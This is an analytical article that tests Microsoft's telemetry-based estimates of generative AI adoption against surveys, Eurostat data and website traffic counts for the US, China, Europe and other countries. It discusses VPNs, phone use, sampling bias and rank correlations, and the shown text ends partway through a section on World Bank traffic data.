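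VPNs could also inflate DeepSeek's measured market share. People in Russia and Iran can open DeepSeek directly but may need a VPN for ChatGPT. If 50 of the 200 AI users in the example use DeepSeek without a VPN, its true share is 25%. With the 100 VPN users missing from the country's data, its measured share is 50 out of 100, or 50%. Microsoft may therefore overestimate DeepSeek's share in Russia, Iran and Belarus because it counts some of their ChatGPT users in other countries.

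Those other countries would gain AI users they don't have, which AIport doesn't discuss. The effect would be negligible in a large country but might matter in a small one with many VPN servers. Singapore is a convenient server location for people in China, and 0.1% of China's working-age population is nearly a million people, roughly a quarter of Singapore's working-age population. There is no evidence that such users account for Singapore's high figure, and the 90-minute filter might remove many of them if Microsoft applies it separately in each country. Microsoft could check by comparing users' IP addresses with the region and language settings on their computers.

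### Microsoft's defence of the measure

AI User Share may well be the strongest measure available for comparing 147 economies, as Microsoft maintains, since few surveys ask the same question in that many places, and counts of ChatGPT visits would be even less useful in China. But for China alone, CNNIC's survey and QuestMobile's app counts are both better evidence of how many people use AI.

The checks in the technical paper don't help with these countries either. Misra and colleagues compared their estimates with Google searches for "ChatGPT" and found similar enthusiasm in several developing countries, including Peru, Nepal and Pakistan. This comparison can't test the estimate for China, where the government blocks Google and most people use Chinese chatbots.

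Microsoft's maps already have an "insufficient data" category. Russia and Iran could be moved into it with little effect on the world total. Leaving out China would be harder, because the world figure would then exclude 18% of working-age people. Microsoft could instead publish the world figure with and without China, and print CNNIC's count next to its own estimate.

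## Surveys of Americans find about twice as many users

The United States is a fairer test of Microsoft's method than China because Microsoft has records from at least 16 million Americans, its list covers the chatbots most of them use, and pollsters ask Americans about AI nearly every month. Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*, a website that charts a repeated national survey, puts the share of people aged 18 to 64 who use generative AI at 60.8% in August 2026. Microsoft's figure for the second quarter was 33.0%.

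The age groups differ slightly because Microsoft includes people aged 15 to 17. They make up about 6% of Americans between 15 and 64, so even if none of them used AI, the survey's figure would only fall to about 57%.

### How the survey works

The tracker's numbers come from the Real-Time Population Survey, an online survey of working-age adults that has run since 2020. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming added questions about generative AI in 2024 and have since collected more than 40,000 responses in nine rounds. They copy many of their questions on jobs and earnings from the Current Population Survey, the US government's main household survey of employment. This lets them weight the answers to match the population and check the results against official statistics.

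Respondents first read a definition of generative AI as technology that creates text, images, audio or video in response to prompts, with ChatGPT, Gemini and Midjourney as examples. As Bick, Blandin and Deming explain in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*, people with a job are then asked "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" and whether they use it outside their job. People without a job get one general question. Anyone who answers yes to any question counts as a user.

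None of these questions sets a time limit, but follow-up questions ask about the previous week. Digital Scholarship's *Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis*, a blog post that quotes the first results, gives these figures for August 2024:

| | Any use | At least once in the last week | Daily |
|---|---|---|---|
| For work (employed people) | 28% | 24.1% | 10.9% |
| Outside work (everyone aged 18 to 64) | 32.7% | 25.9% | 6.4% |

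Most people who called themselves users had therefore used AI in the past week, but far fewer used it every day.

The survey's estimates are also uncertain. In *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024) first put overall use in August 2024 at 39%, but their current series has 44.6% for that quarter. Their revised working paper reported nearly 40% for late 2024, but the journal version has 45%. The interviews could not be repeated, so these changes of about five points presumably come from new weights or new rules for discarding poor responses.

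Single survey rounds can also be erratic. Nordqvist (2026), in *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI*, reported that 45.2% of employed people used generative AI for work in May 2026, up from 40.7% in November 2025. By August the share had fallen to 40.5%. Chance would not normally produce a drop of almost five points in samples this large. The summer holidays could be partly responsible, but a sudden real decline in AI use at work seems unlikely.

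### The gap since early 2025

Microsoft's figures can be compared with the survey's over four periods. For the half-years, the survey figures in the table are averages of two quarters. The last column comes from a separate series, Bick, Blandin and Deming's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Use Last Week Outside of Work*.

| Period | Microsoft | Survey, any use | Survey ÷ Microsoft | Survey, used outside work last week |
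|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 26.3% | 49.9% | 1.90 | 36.4% |
| Second half of 2025 | 28.3% | 55.2% | 1.95 | 42.3% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 31.3% | 57.9% | 1.85 | 44.6% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 33.0% | 61.8% | 1.87 | 47.9% |

From the first half of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026, the gap between Microsoft's figure and the survey's widened from 23.6 to 28.8 percentage points, but the ratio hardly changed, because Microsoft's figure grew by 25% and the survey's by 24%. This is good evidence for the growth Microsoft reports in the US, even if its estimate of the share of users is wrong. In China, by contrast, other counts grew much faster than Microsoft's figure.

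The match is weaker at the start. In the technical paper, Misra and colleagues describe American use as steady at around 25% in the months before and after DeepSeek's launch in January 2025. But in the survey, the share reporting any use rose from 46.3% in the last quarter of 2024 to 51.9% in the second quarter of 2025, and the share reporting weekly use outside work rose from 32.0% to 38.3%. If Microsoft's 25% had grown at the same rate as any use in the survey, it would have reached 28%.

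### Which frequency of use matches Microsoft's figure

Microsoft seems to count anyone who visits an AI site even once in the period, so its figure should be close to the share of people who use AI at least monthly. It is much lower. The polling company Verasight asked 1,000 adults in June 2025 how often they used generative AI. Adding up the answers in Verasight's *Half of Americans rarely or never use generative AI* gives:

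| Uses generative AI at least | Share of adults |
|---|---|
| Several times a day | 13.1% |
| Once a day | 19.1% |
| Several times a week | 35.8% |
| Once a week | 42.1% |
| Several times a month | 50.1% |
| Occasionally | 70.4% |

Microsoft's figures for the two halves of 2025, 26.3% and 28.3%, fall between the shares of Verasight's respondents who use AI daily and several times a week. Verasight's sample includes people over 64, who use AI less, so Microsoft's figures would be a little closer to the daily share if the sample covered only working-age people.

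A poll by the research organisation Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos found that in March 2026, 50% of US adults had used an AI service in the past week (Ipsos, *Half of Americans report using AI services*, 2026). Only 8% used AI on at least six days a week, according to Edelman's *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled*. Microsoft's estimate for that quarter, 31.3%, is again between the two.

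One exception is a 2025 YouGov poll, cited in Brookings' *How are Americans using AI*, in which 56% of adults used AI tools but only 28% used them weekly. The weekly figure nearly matches Microsoft's 28.3% but is far below those from Verasight, Ipsos and the Real-Time Population Survey.

Microsoft's estimate therefore best matches the share of people who use AI on several days a week. Microsoft doesn't define users this way, but its data may record only part of each person's AI use, which would make frequent users more likely to be counted. Suppose each day of AI use has a 5% chance of being recorded. A person who uses AI on 20 days a month would be detected in 64% of months, compared with only 10% for a person who uses it on two days a month.

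If so, Microsoft's figure will also rise when existing users use AI more often. Edelman found that the share of adults using AI at least six days a week rose from 8% in March 2026 to 19% in August, so Microsoft's figures for the second half of 2026 could show a jump that isn't mainly due to new users.

### What pollsters ask and whom they ask

Early 2026 is a good time to compare surveys because several took place within a few weeks of each other. They gave quite different figures for AI use at work:

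- Gallup found that 50% of employees used AI in their jobs, 28% used it at least a few times a week and 13% used it daily, according to Tech Newsday's *AI use hits 50% of U.S. workforce*.
- Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, found that 43% of workers used generative AI for their job.
- In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI* (2026), 38% of employed adults used chatbots for tasks at work.

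The order follows the breadth of the questions. Gallup asks about "artificial intelligence", which includes much more than chatbots. eMarketer's *Frequency of AI Use Among US Employees, Q2 2023-Q3 2025* (2025) lists Gallup's possible answers, which go down to less than once a year. The usual headline figure includes people who use AI only a few times a year. Bick and colleagues ask about generative AI, and Pew asks about chatbots, the narrowest category.

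Pew's figure for use of any kind was 49% of adults, as Windows Report notes in *AI Goes Mainstream as 49% of U.S. Adults Use Chatbots*. The Real-Time Population Survey found 57.9% for the same quarter, but Pew includes people over 64, who make up about 23% of adults. If they use chatbots at half the rate of younger people, Pew's result implies that about 55% of people aged 18 to 64 use them. The two results would then be close, although Pew interviewed only 5,119 people and worded its question differently.

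Results depend heavily on wording when pollsters ask about something other than chatbots. Brookings cites an earlier Pew survey in which 57% of adults said they interacted with AI at least several times a week, while only 33% had ever used a chatbot. It also cites a study by Gallup and Telescope in which 99% of Americans used a product with AI features every week, such as a navigation app, but only 36% realised that these products use AI. USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI* gives only 35.1% for a June 2025 question about using AI at home to find information, probably because the question covers just one purpose.

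Some changes between surveys are hard to believe. The research company Edison found that 52% of Americans used AI weekly in February 2026 and 65% in May. PPC Land's *65% of Americans now use AI weekly* (2026) presents this increase as 35.6 million new users. Each figure comes from a survey of about 1,000 adults, so chance could account for perhaps four of the 13 points. In the Real-Time Population Survey, overall use rose by only four points from the first quarter to the second.

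### Possible causes of the gap

**Reference period.** The survey question "Do you use Generative AI?" sets no time limit, so an American who asks ChatGPT a question every few months can truthfully say yes but will appear in few of Microsoft's monthly records. In the second quarter of 2026, 47.9% of working-age adults had used AI outside work in the previous week. The monthly share must be at least that high, so the missing time limit explains at most 13.9 points of the 28.8-point gap, or less than half. The true figure is probably lower, because the 47.9% leaves out people who use AI only at work or only every few weeks.

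Services missing from Microsoft's list matter much less in the United States than in China. Ipsos (2026) asked Americans in March which services they had used in the past week, and 31% had used ChatGPT, 21% Gemini, 11% Copilot, 8% Meta AI and 5% Grok. All of these are on Microsoft's list, and only 2% of respondents named a service outside the poll's list. The percentage of adults who used ChatGPT in that one week is about the same as Microsoft's estimate for all services together.

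Some of these people may have used Meta AI inside WhatsApp or Instagram, where Microsoft probably doesn't record it. But leaving out every Meta AI user would lower weekly use only from 50% to 42%, even if none of them had used anything else. Others may have ticked Gemini because they had read an AI-written summary in Google's search results. Bick and colleagues think the opposite error is more common. They call their estimates a lower bound because respondents may not think of such summaries as AI. Pew's results partly support this. According to Digital Applied's *Pew 2026* (2026), 60% of adults read AI summaries, so at least 11% read them without saying that they use chatbots.

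**Phone-only users.** Microsoft infers AI use on phones from general web traffic, which could easily produce a gap this large. If phones and computers had equal traffic in the United States, Microsoft's estimate of 33.0% would correspond to 18% of working-age people using AI on a computer and 18% on a phone. With the same computer share, the phone share would have to double to 36% for the total to reach 47.9%, the survey's figure for weekly use outside work. Phone use that high seems quite possible for an app as popular as ChatGPT, but none of these surveys shows how many people use AI only on their phones.

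**Online samples.** People who fill in online surveys for small payments probably spend more time on the internet than others, and weighting by age or education can't fully correct for this. Bick and colleagues paid a commercial provider $1.74 to $3.89 per response for their international survey, and they acknowledge that its online panel is not necessarily a random sample.

Two Epoch AI polls suggest how large the bias might be. *Polling on AI usage* (Epoch AI, 2025) describes an online poll in which 3,382 of 5,660 respondents, or 60%, had used AI in the past week. A few months later, the poll with Ipsos found 50%. Ipsos used a panel recruited from randomly selected home addresses, which leaves less room for people to select themselves (Epoch AI, 2026). The 60% is an unweighted count, so the recruitment method may not explain all of the ten-point difference.

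Bick and colleagues also report that their early figures for ChatGPT use closely matched Pew's, which came from a sample of random addresses that included people without internet access. The bias in their survey is therefore probably modest. Sampling can't explain the whole gap, because the address-based Ipsos poll found 50% in a single week, when Microsoft's figure was 31.3%.

People may exaggerate their AI use because it seems modern, or forget a single question they asked a chatbot. But they should remember fairly reliably whether they used AI at all in the past week, and the gap remains large on that question. Ipsos also guards against careless answers by including an invented AI service in its list and, according to Epoch AI (2026), removing anyone who claims to have used it.

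The best test would be to survey people whose behaviour researchers can also observe. Pew Research Center (2025) came close to this by analysing about 2.5 million webpage visits by 900 adults who agreed to share their browsing data for March 2025. Asking such a group whether they had used AI that month, and on which devices, would show how often people misremember and how much use is missing from computer records.

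**Undetected use on computers.** Microsoft may also miss many people on the devices it observes. About three quarters of Americans aged 18 to 64 have a job, and 45.2% of employed people used generative AI for work in May 2026. So about a third of the age group used it for work, which is about the same share as Microsoft estimates for all purposes on all devices. Pew's lower figure of 38% would still be more than a quarter of the age group. Much of this use must happen on office computers, but the calculation for phones above implies that only 18% of working-age Americans use AI on any computer.

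Some of this AI use may happen in employers' own AI tools, on machines where the employer has turned off optional data sharing, or in Chrome, if Microsoft records only Edge.

The other causes don't explain the whole gap, even with generous allowances for them. Suppose the 47.9% who used AI outside work in the past week is reduced by a sixth, in line with the difference between Epoch AI's two polls, and nobody aged 15 to 17 is assumed to use AI. That still leaves about 38%, five points above Microsoft's figure, without counting people who use AI only at work or less than weekly. Microsoft's estimate for the United States is therefore very probably too low, and the most likely reasons are phones and undetected computer use.

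### Microsoft's case against relying on surveys

Misra and colleagues prefer usage data to surveys because usage data show what people do rather than what they say they do. They also argue that telemetry can reveal changes within days or weeks, while surveys come out once or twice a year. They add that a single method covers 147 economies, while comparable surveys are scarce outside the United States.

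The first argument applies to only part of the American figure. Microsoft observes visits to AI sites on Windows computers, but it estimates AI use on phones from a ratio of web traffic, without observing any. If phone and computer traffic were equal, almost half of its 33.0% would come from that estimate. Respondents' memories of the previous week seem a better guide to AI use on phones than a traffic ratio.

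Usage records can be misleading too. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) compares workers' answers about which tasks they use AI for with classifications of chats with Claude, ChatGPT and Copilot. No two of the four sources had a correlation above 0.4, so the chat logs disagreed with each other as well as with the survey. The economists attribute much of this to missing context, because a request to edit a text usually doesn't show whether the user is a lawyer or a scientist. More than 15% of the ChatGPT conversations were classified as editing documents, although only 2.4% of workers have an occupation that officially includes this task. The study doesn't test whether people correctly remember if they used AI.

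In practice, survey results have come out sooner than Microsoft's estimates. Nordqvist reported the results of the May 2026 survey on 13 July, while Microsoft published its second-quarter figures on 21 September. Edison released its May results in the same month. Microsoft could probably produce weekly American estimates, but it has so far published only half-yearly and quarterly ones. The surveys also showed growth in early 2025 that barely appeared in Microsoft's data.

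The argument about coverage is much stronger. Microsoft's estimates cover 147 economies, while the Real-Time Population Survey covers only the United States, and many poor countries have no recent survey at all. But using the same formula everywhere makes the estimates comparable only if the formula misses a similar fraction of users in each country.

Microsoft's researchers check their results against surveys, but only for patterns. In the county paper, Misra and colleagues note that Pew and Gallup also find more AI use among young adults, and they cite earlier work by Bick, Blandin and Deming on which occupations use AI. They don't mention that the same economists find almost twice as many users overall. They concede that their checks can't rule out a bias shared by all counties.

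### Does the low figure explain the American rank?

The United States has ranked between 21st and 24th in every issue so far. Microsoft attributes the low rank partly to the gap between city and countryside, but that gap can't explain much. If the whole country used AI at the same rate as its metropolitan counties, the national figure for the first quarter of 2026 would rise by only 1.6 percentage points, to 32.9%. The United Kingdom was already at 38.9% half a year earlier.

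If Microsoft missed half of the users in every country, correcting the error would double every figure but leave the United States' rank unchanged. That rank is too low only if Microsoft misses a larger share of users in the United States than in other countries. Replacing Microsoft's figure for the United States with the survey's 55.2% for the second half of 2025 would lift the country to third place, but the comparison would be unfair because surveys might also find more users in other countries.

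Comparing countries fairly requires the same survey in each, and *Mind the Gap* contains one. In early 2026, Bick and colleagues asked workers in the United States and six European countries whether they used generative AI for their jobs. The United States ranked first at 43%, followed by the United Kingdom at 36%. In Microsoft's figures for the first half of 2025, the United States ranked sixth of the same seven countries, ahead of only Italy. France ranked first at 40.9%, although Bick and colleagues count it among the European countries where adoption is much lower. Microsoft's figure for the United States would have to be 1.56 times as high to overtake France's, if France's stayed the same.

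The survey covers only workers' use of AI on the job, so the French could still be ahead if they use AI far more in their free time or while studying. But that difference would have to be very large, and it is more likely that Microsoft's method undercounts Americans more than it does the French. The American rank therefore looks even less reliable than the American trend, and it is weak evidence that the United States lags behind Western Europe in using AI.

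## Official and international surveys, country by country

Europe is the best place to check both Microsoft's ranking of countries and its percentages, because statistical offices in 33 European countries asked people the same question about generative AI in 2025. Microsoft has estimates for 27 of them. Its ranking agrees only moderately with the one from the surveys, and some of the largest disagreements probably come from Microsoft's method.

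### What Eurostat asked

Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, publishes a yearly survey of how people use digital technology. In 2025 the survey asked for the first time whether people had used generative AI tools in the last three months to create content such as text, images, programming code or videos. According to Our World in Data's *Share of people in European countries using generative AI tools* (2026), about 330,000 people aged 16 to 74 in the EU took part, in person, by telephone or online. That is an average of about 12,000 per country, enough to keep the chance error in a typical country below one percentage point.

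Most countries interview people in the second quarter and ask about the previous three months, as Eurostat's *Use of artificial intelligence by individuals* (2026) explains. The answers therefore describe roughly the first months of 2025, so Microsoft's estimates for the first half of that year are the closest match. Euronews (2026) and the Lisbon Council's *People who used generative AI tools (2025)* both wrongly date the answers to "the last three months of 2025".

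The age groups differ more than they did in the American comparison. Only 7% of people aged 65 to 74 had used generative AI, compared with 32.7% of everyone surveyed in the EU. If the older group makes up 15% of people aged 16 to 74, the share among those aged 16 to 64 is

(32.7% − 0.15 × 7%) / 0.85 ≈ 37%

A fair comparison with Microsoft's figures requires raising Eurostat's percentages by about a seventh. The adjustment varies somewhat with each country's age mix, but not enough to change the ranking much.

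The wording could also lower the survey's results. Someone who asks ChatGPT factual questions may answer no because they don't think of this as creating content. The question also has to work in many languages, and countries use different mixes of interviews and online forms, so small differences between countries in the survey also deserve some caution.

### The two rankings

The table shows 15 of the 27 countries, but the ranks are among all 27. The last column is the squared difference between the two ranks. Eurostat's figures come from the Lisbon Council's copy of the data, and Microsoft's come from the January report.

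| Country | Eurostat, 2025 | Microsoft, first half of 2025 | Eurostat rank | Microsoft rank | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 56.3% | 45.3% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Denmark | 48.4% | 26.6% | 2 | 11 | 81 |
| Switzerland | 47.0% | 32.4% | 3 | 7 | 16 |
| Finland | 46.3% | 25.6% | 4 | 16 | 144 |
| Ireland | 44.9% | 41.7% | 5 | 2 | 9 |
| Netherlands | 44.7% | 36.3% | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Greece | 44.1% | 17.7% | 7 | 25 | 324 |
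| Portugal | 38.7% | 22.4% | 11 | 19 | 64 |
| Spain | 37.9% | 39.7% | 12 | 4 | 64 |
| France | 37.5% | 40.9% | 14 | 3 | 121 |
| Germany | 32.3% | 26.5% | 17 | 12 | 25 |
| Hungary | 29.6% | 27.9% | 19 | 10 | 81 |
| Poland | 22.7% | 26.4% | 21 | 13 | 64 |
| Italy | 19.9% | 25.8% | 24 | 15 | 81 |
| Romania | 17.8% | 15.3% | 26 | 26 | 0 |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how similar two rankings are. It is 1 if they are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The squared differences in the table add up to 1,075. The other twelve countries (Austria, Belgium, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Bulgaria, Croatia, Czechia, Lithuania, Serbia, Slovakia, Slovenia, Sweden and Türkiye) add only 120.5. With 27 countries, the correlation is

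1 − 6 × 1,195.5 / (27 × (27² − 1)) = 1 − 7,173 / 19,656 ≈ 0.64

Greece accounts for more than a quarter of the total, and without it the correlation is 0.72. With Microsoft's figures for the second half of 2025 instead, the correlation is 0.63, so the choice of period makes little difference.

Rich countries tend to have more AI users in both sources, which may explain part of the 0.64 correlation, and income alone matches Eurostat's ranking more closely than Microsoft's estimates do. For 22 of the countries (all except Slovenia, Spain, Sweden, Switzerland and Türkiye), ranking by the GDP per person that Misra and colleagues list gives a correlation of 0.82 with Eurostat's ranking, compared with 0.59 for Microsoft's ranking.

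 In other words, a country's income predicts its place in the survey better than Microsoft's estimate does.

Microsoft's ranking also follows income closely, with a correlation of 0.80. A partial correlation shows how much agreement with the survey remains once income is taken out:

(0.589 − 0.825 × 0.796) / √((1 − 0.825²) × (1 − 0.796²)) ≈ −0.2

With so few countries, −0.2 can't be distinguished from zero, and without Greece the result is almost exactly zero. So if two European countries are about equally rich, Microsoft's figures don't help predict which has the higher share of AI users in the survey. Hungary and Greece, for example, both have a GDP per person of $22,000 to $23,500, but Microsoft puts Hungary 10 points ahead, while Eurostat puts Greece almost 15 points ahead.

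Hungary is a weak example in one respect, because something is wrong with its survey data. Euronews (2026) reports that 2.1% of Hungarians used generative AI privately and 1.3% for work, and Yanatma (2025), in *ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and others*, gives 1% for formal education. These add up to less than 5%, but the total share of Hungarians who used it is given as 29.6%. The total may still be right, since the error could be only in the follow-up questions.

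The levels differ less than in the United States. In the median country, Eurostat's figure is 1.25 times Microsoft's, or about 1.4 times after the age correction. But the ratio ranges from 0.77 in Italy to 2.5 in Greece, so multiplying all of Microsoft's figures by the same number would not make them match Eurostat's.

### Denmark, Finland and the correction for low opt-in rates

Microsoft estimates that between 25.4% and 26.7% of the population uses generative AI in each of Denmark, Germany, Poland, Czechia, Italy, Finland and Bulgaria. In Eurostat's survey, the same seven countries range from 19.9% to 48.4%. Denmark's GDP per person is also more than four times Bulgaria's, so it would be surprising if AI use were equally common in all seven.

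The gap is just as wide for AI use at work, which Windows computers should record better than private use on phones. Euronews (2026) reports that 27.2% of people in Denmark and 25.1% in Finland used AI for work, compared with between 8.0% and 8.5% in Italy, Poland and Bulgaria. Denmark's figure for work use is higher than Microsoft's estimate of the share of people there who use AI for any purpose.

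Microsoft's correction for low opt-in rates could produce this pattern, because blending with the global average would lower the estimates for Denmark and Finland and could raise those for Italy, Poland and Bulgaria. Misra and colleagues don't name the European countries where opt-in rates are very low.

A comparison with Norway shows what it would take. Suppose both countries have a device factor and a mobile factor of 1, and Norway's data need no blending. Running Microsoft's formula backwards then gives an AI share among Microsoft users of 26.1% in Norway and 14.4% in Denmark. In Eurostat's survey, Danish use is 86% of Norwegian use, which would imply 22.4% for Denmark before blending. If the global average were 12% and Denmark's opt-in rate 23% of the world's, the formula would give

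12% × 0.77 + 22.4% × 0.23 ≈ 14.4%

These inputs are invented, but not extreme for a country where the vast majority refuse to share data. The explanation fails if the global average is above 14.4%, because blending can't pull a country's estimate below that average. Microsoft could settle the question by publishing the average and Denmark's opt-in rate.

Denmark's use of generative AI is probably not below the level expected from its income, because Eurostat's survey found high use there and is better evidence in this case than Microsoft's low estimate. Misra and colleagues treated the low estimate as accurate, and suggested public sentiment, education, workplace use or regulation as possible reasons for the shortfall. Colin van Noordt, a researcher at KU Leuven, told Yanatma that the high use in Eurostat's results was due to Denmark's advanced digitalisation.

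### Greece and people who use AI only now and then

Blending with the global average is a poor explanation for Greece's low figure. If blending produces about 26% for countries like Bulgaria and Italy, it should not pull Greece down to 17.7% unless Greece has far fewer computers or much less phone traffic than they do.

Yanatma reports that 41% of Greeks used AI for personal reasons and 16% for work, whereas the Dutch figures are almost equal, at 28% and 27%. Personal use probably happens more on phones, which Microsoft doesn't observe. But Greece's share for work is also twice Italy's, and Microsoft still puts Italy eight points higher than Greece.

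How often people use AI may matter more than whether they use it at all. Special Eurobarometer 572, a survey for the European Commission, measured frequency of use in February and March 2026. It covered 26,494 people aged 15 and over, roughly 1,000 per country. According to MaltaToday's *Malta has EU’s highest use of generative AI*, only 12% of Greeks used generative AI every day for work or study, the lowest share in the EU, where the average was 20%. Portugal was next at 14% and had the lowest daily use in private life, at 13%.

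Greece and Portugal also have two of the largest gaps between Eurostat and Microsoft. Eurostat counts anyone who used AI at least once in three months, while Microsoft's American figures best match the share of people who use it several days a week. If the same is true in Europe, a country with many occasional users would rank high with Eurostat and low with Microsoft, and both rankings could be right because they measure different levels of use.

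The surveys don't always agree. In the Eurobarometer, 33% of Croatians said they used generative AI daily in their private lives. In Eurostat's survey a year earlier, only 27.5% said they had used it at all in the previous three months. Use may have grown quickly, but a rise that large suggests that the two surveys reached different people or that respondents understood the questions differently.

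Microsoft's estimate for France is harder to defend than its estimate for Greece. Microsoft ranks France third of the 27 countries, but Eurostat ranks it 14th. The Brussels Times' *Deepfakes, sovereignty and generative tools* lists it with Portugal, Greece and Romania among the countries where Eurobarometer respondents tended to report lower use. Bick and colleagues' survey of workers also placed it well behind the United States. Occasional use can't explain the gap, since France ranks no higher when people report how often they use AI. Blending can't explain it either, because it only moves countries towards the average. A high ratio of phone to desktop traffic could raise Microsoft's estimate, or French people who share their data may use AI more than those who don't.

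The Eurobarometer found that about 40% of EU citizens used generative AI at least weekly, according to HTN's *European survey reveals 40 percent using generative AI tools at least weekly*, compared with an average of 36.9% across Microsoft's estimates for Germany, France, Italy, Spain and Poland in the same quarter. In the United States, Ipsos found 50% weekly use when Microsoft's figure was 31.3%. Both surveys include people over 64, so the comparison is reasonably fair, and it supports the suspicion that Microsoft undercounts Americans more than Europeans.

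### Growth in Europe, South Korea and Japan

Eurostat has asked about generative AI in its survey only once, so it has no growth figures yet to compare with Microsoft's. It plans its next update for April 2027.

The European Central Bank's monthly survey of about 20,000 people in 11 countries has asked workers about AI over a longer period. The Brussels Times' *AI makes its way into the office* (2026) reports that the share of workers using AI rose from 26% in 2024 to 52% in 2026, an average increase of about 41% a year. Microsoft's figures for Germany, France and Italy rose by about 17% between the first half of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, and Spain's by 11%. The survey asks workers about AI in general, so its rates aren't directly comparable with Microsoft's, but both sources show a clear rise.

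Microsoft reports much faster growth in South Korea and Japan than worldwide. Between the first half of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, AI User Share grew by 57% in South Korea and 48% in Japan, where it reached 24.7%, according to 凤凰网. The world figure grew by 25%. RYT9 reports that South Korea rose from 25th place to 12th.

The European surveys don't cover South Korea or Japan, and Microsoft's supporting evidence is indirect. Microsoft cites better Korean and Japanese language models, which could explain a rise in use but don't confirm one. It also reports that Japanese developers uploaded 129% more code changes to GitHub than a year earlier, well above the worldwide increase, but developers are too small a group to confirm a rise across the whole population.

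A household survey that asks the same question each year would be a much better test. Its share of AI users could grow by less than 57% and still support Microsoft's Korean figure. If half of South Koreans already used AI occasionally in early 2025, growth of 57% would take the share to 78%, which is unlikely in so short a time. The survey should also ask how often people use AI, since Microsoft's figure may rise when occasional users become regular ones.

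### Online polls in poorer countries

International opinion polls often interview people online because this is cheap and makes it easy to ask the same questions in dozens of countries. In rich countries nearly everyone is online, so the resulting bias is usually moderate. In poorer countries an online poll leaves out much of the population.

The technical paper's figures imply that about 71% of Indians and 39% of Nigerians use the internet. If a poll perfectly represented each country's internet users and found that 80% of them used AI, the share of the whole population using AI would be about 57% in India but only about 31% in Nigeria.

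Online polls rarely represent internet users perfectly either. People are easier to recruit if they have a good connection, time to spare and the confidence to read a long questionnaire, and these people are more likely than other internet users to live in cities and to have been to university. Offering the questionnaire only in English or another official language narrows the group further.

An invented country shows how large the effect can be. Of 1,000 people, 390 are online:

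- 80 are graduates in cities, and 60 of them use AI (75%).
- 310 are other internet users, and 45 of them use AI (14.5%).

The country has 105 AI users, or 10.5% of its people. If nine out of ten respondents to an online poll are city graduates, the poll will find that 69% use AI. Weighting the answers by age and sex would not help much, because the young women and older men in the sample would still mostly be city graduates. Weighting by education and place of residence would help more, but the few rural respondents who join an online panel may not be typical of rural people either.

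High AI use in an online poll of Indians or Nigerians is therefore good evidence that AI is popular among educated people with internet access, but not that a larger share of Indians than Germans use it, even if the poll reports a higher percentage for India. Repeating the same kind of poll can still show whether use is growing within this group.

Microsoft's low figures may still be wrong, because its records also start from a privileged group and its 8.7% for Nigeria is only a regional average. The best way to measure use would be to interview people in their homes at randomly chosen addresses, though this costs far more than an online poll.

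### Differences between countries that hold up

Microsoft's ranking is more reliable for large differences. The 27 European countries form 351 pairs, and the table shows how often Eurostat's survey puts a pair in the opposite order:

| Gap in Microsoft's figures | Pairs | Opposite order in the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 5 points | 121 | 48 (40%) |
| 5 to 10 points | 91 | 25 (27%) |
| 10 points or more | 139 | 18 (13%) |

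If the two sources were unrelated, about half of the pairs would be in the opposite order. When two countries are less than five points apart in Microsoft's figures, those figures therefore predict their order in the survey only slightly better than chance. All 18 reversals among the pairs with the widest gaps involve Denmark, Finland, France, Greece or Spain.

Seven countries are in the top ten of both rankings: Norway, Ireland, the Netherlands, Belgium, Switzerland, Sweden and Austria. Bosnia and Herzegovina, Serbia, Romania and Türkiye are in the bottom five of both. Each of the seven leads each of these four by at least nine points in Microsoft's figures and at least 19 in Eurostat's. Norway's first place among these countries is also well supported, since it leads by more than three points in one source and almost eight in the other.

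The evidence does not support Microsoft's claim that France and Spain are among Europe's leaders, or its low ranks for Denmark and Finland. Greece's position depends on whether occasional users count. Eurostat's survey doesn't cover the UAE or Singapore, so it can't confirm or refute Microsoft's ranking of them as the top two countries.

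## Website traffic and AI companies' own user counts

Website traffic data and AI companies' own records cover most of the world, including the UAE and Singapore. They support Singapore's high rank but not the UAE's, and they suggest that Microsoft's world total is too low.

### ChatGPT visits per internet user

*Who on Earth Is Using Generative AI?* (Liu and Wang, 2024), a World Bank working paper, ranks countries by their visits to ChatGPT per internet user in March 2024. The visit counts come from Semrush, a company that estimates website traffic. Semrush combines the browsing records of a large panel of internet users with data from tracking codes and server logs, estimates total visits with a statistical model, and assigns visits to countries by IP address. The paper examines the 40 most popular AI tools, but its country ranking covers only ChatGPT, which had 82.5% of the traffic.

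Singapore and Brunei tied for first with 2.67 visits per internet user. Suriname was sixth with 1.71, the United States ninth and the UAE 24th. Misra and colleagues object that this method puts Brunei, Suriname, and St. Kitts and Nevis at the top, which they suspect is due to a few heavy users or the difficulty of measuring traffic in tiny populations. St. Kitts and Nevis ranked 21st, but the objection is fair for the other two.

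Liu and Wang warn that VPNs can distort the figures for small countries. Brunei has fewer than half a million people, so its 2.67 visits per internet user amount to about 1.2 million visits a month, compared with 88 million for Indonesia. If 1% of the Indonesian visits had gone through a VPN server in Brunei, they would have added almost two visits per internet user to Brunei's figure.

Liu, Huang and Wang (2025) provide an update with data for April 2025 in *Who on Earth Is Using Generative AI?*, and it supports the suspicion. Neither Brunei nor Suriname is in its top 30, although Brunei's old figure would still have been high enough to make the list. Estonia had 2.12 visits per internet user in March 2024 according to the first paper, but 1.1 in April 2024 according to the second. ChatGPT's worldwide traffic fell by only about a tenth between those two months, so most of the drop probably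 comes from Semrush revising its estimates.

Microsoft keeps odd values out of its ranking by not making separate estimates for very small countries. Brunei isn't on its list, and Suriname gets the same regional average as Venezuela, so Suriname's figure doesn't show how many people there use AI.

### Users and visits in the 2025 update

The first World Bank ranking has another weakness, which is that a country can rank high because many people use ChatGPT or because a few people use it constantly. Liu and colleagues separate the two:

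visits per internet user = share of internet users who use ChatGPT × visits per ChatGPT user

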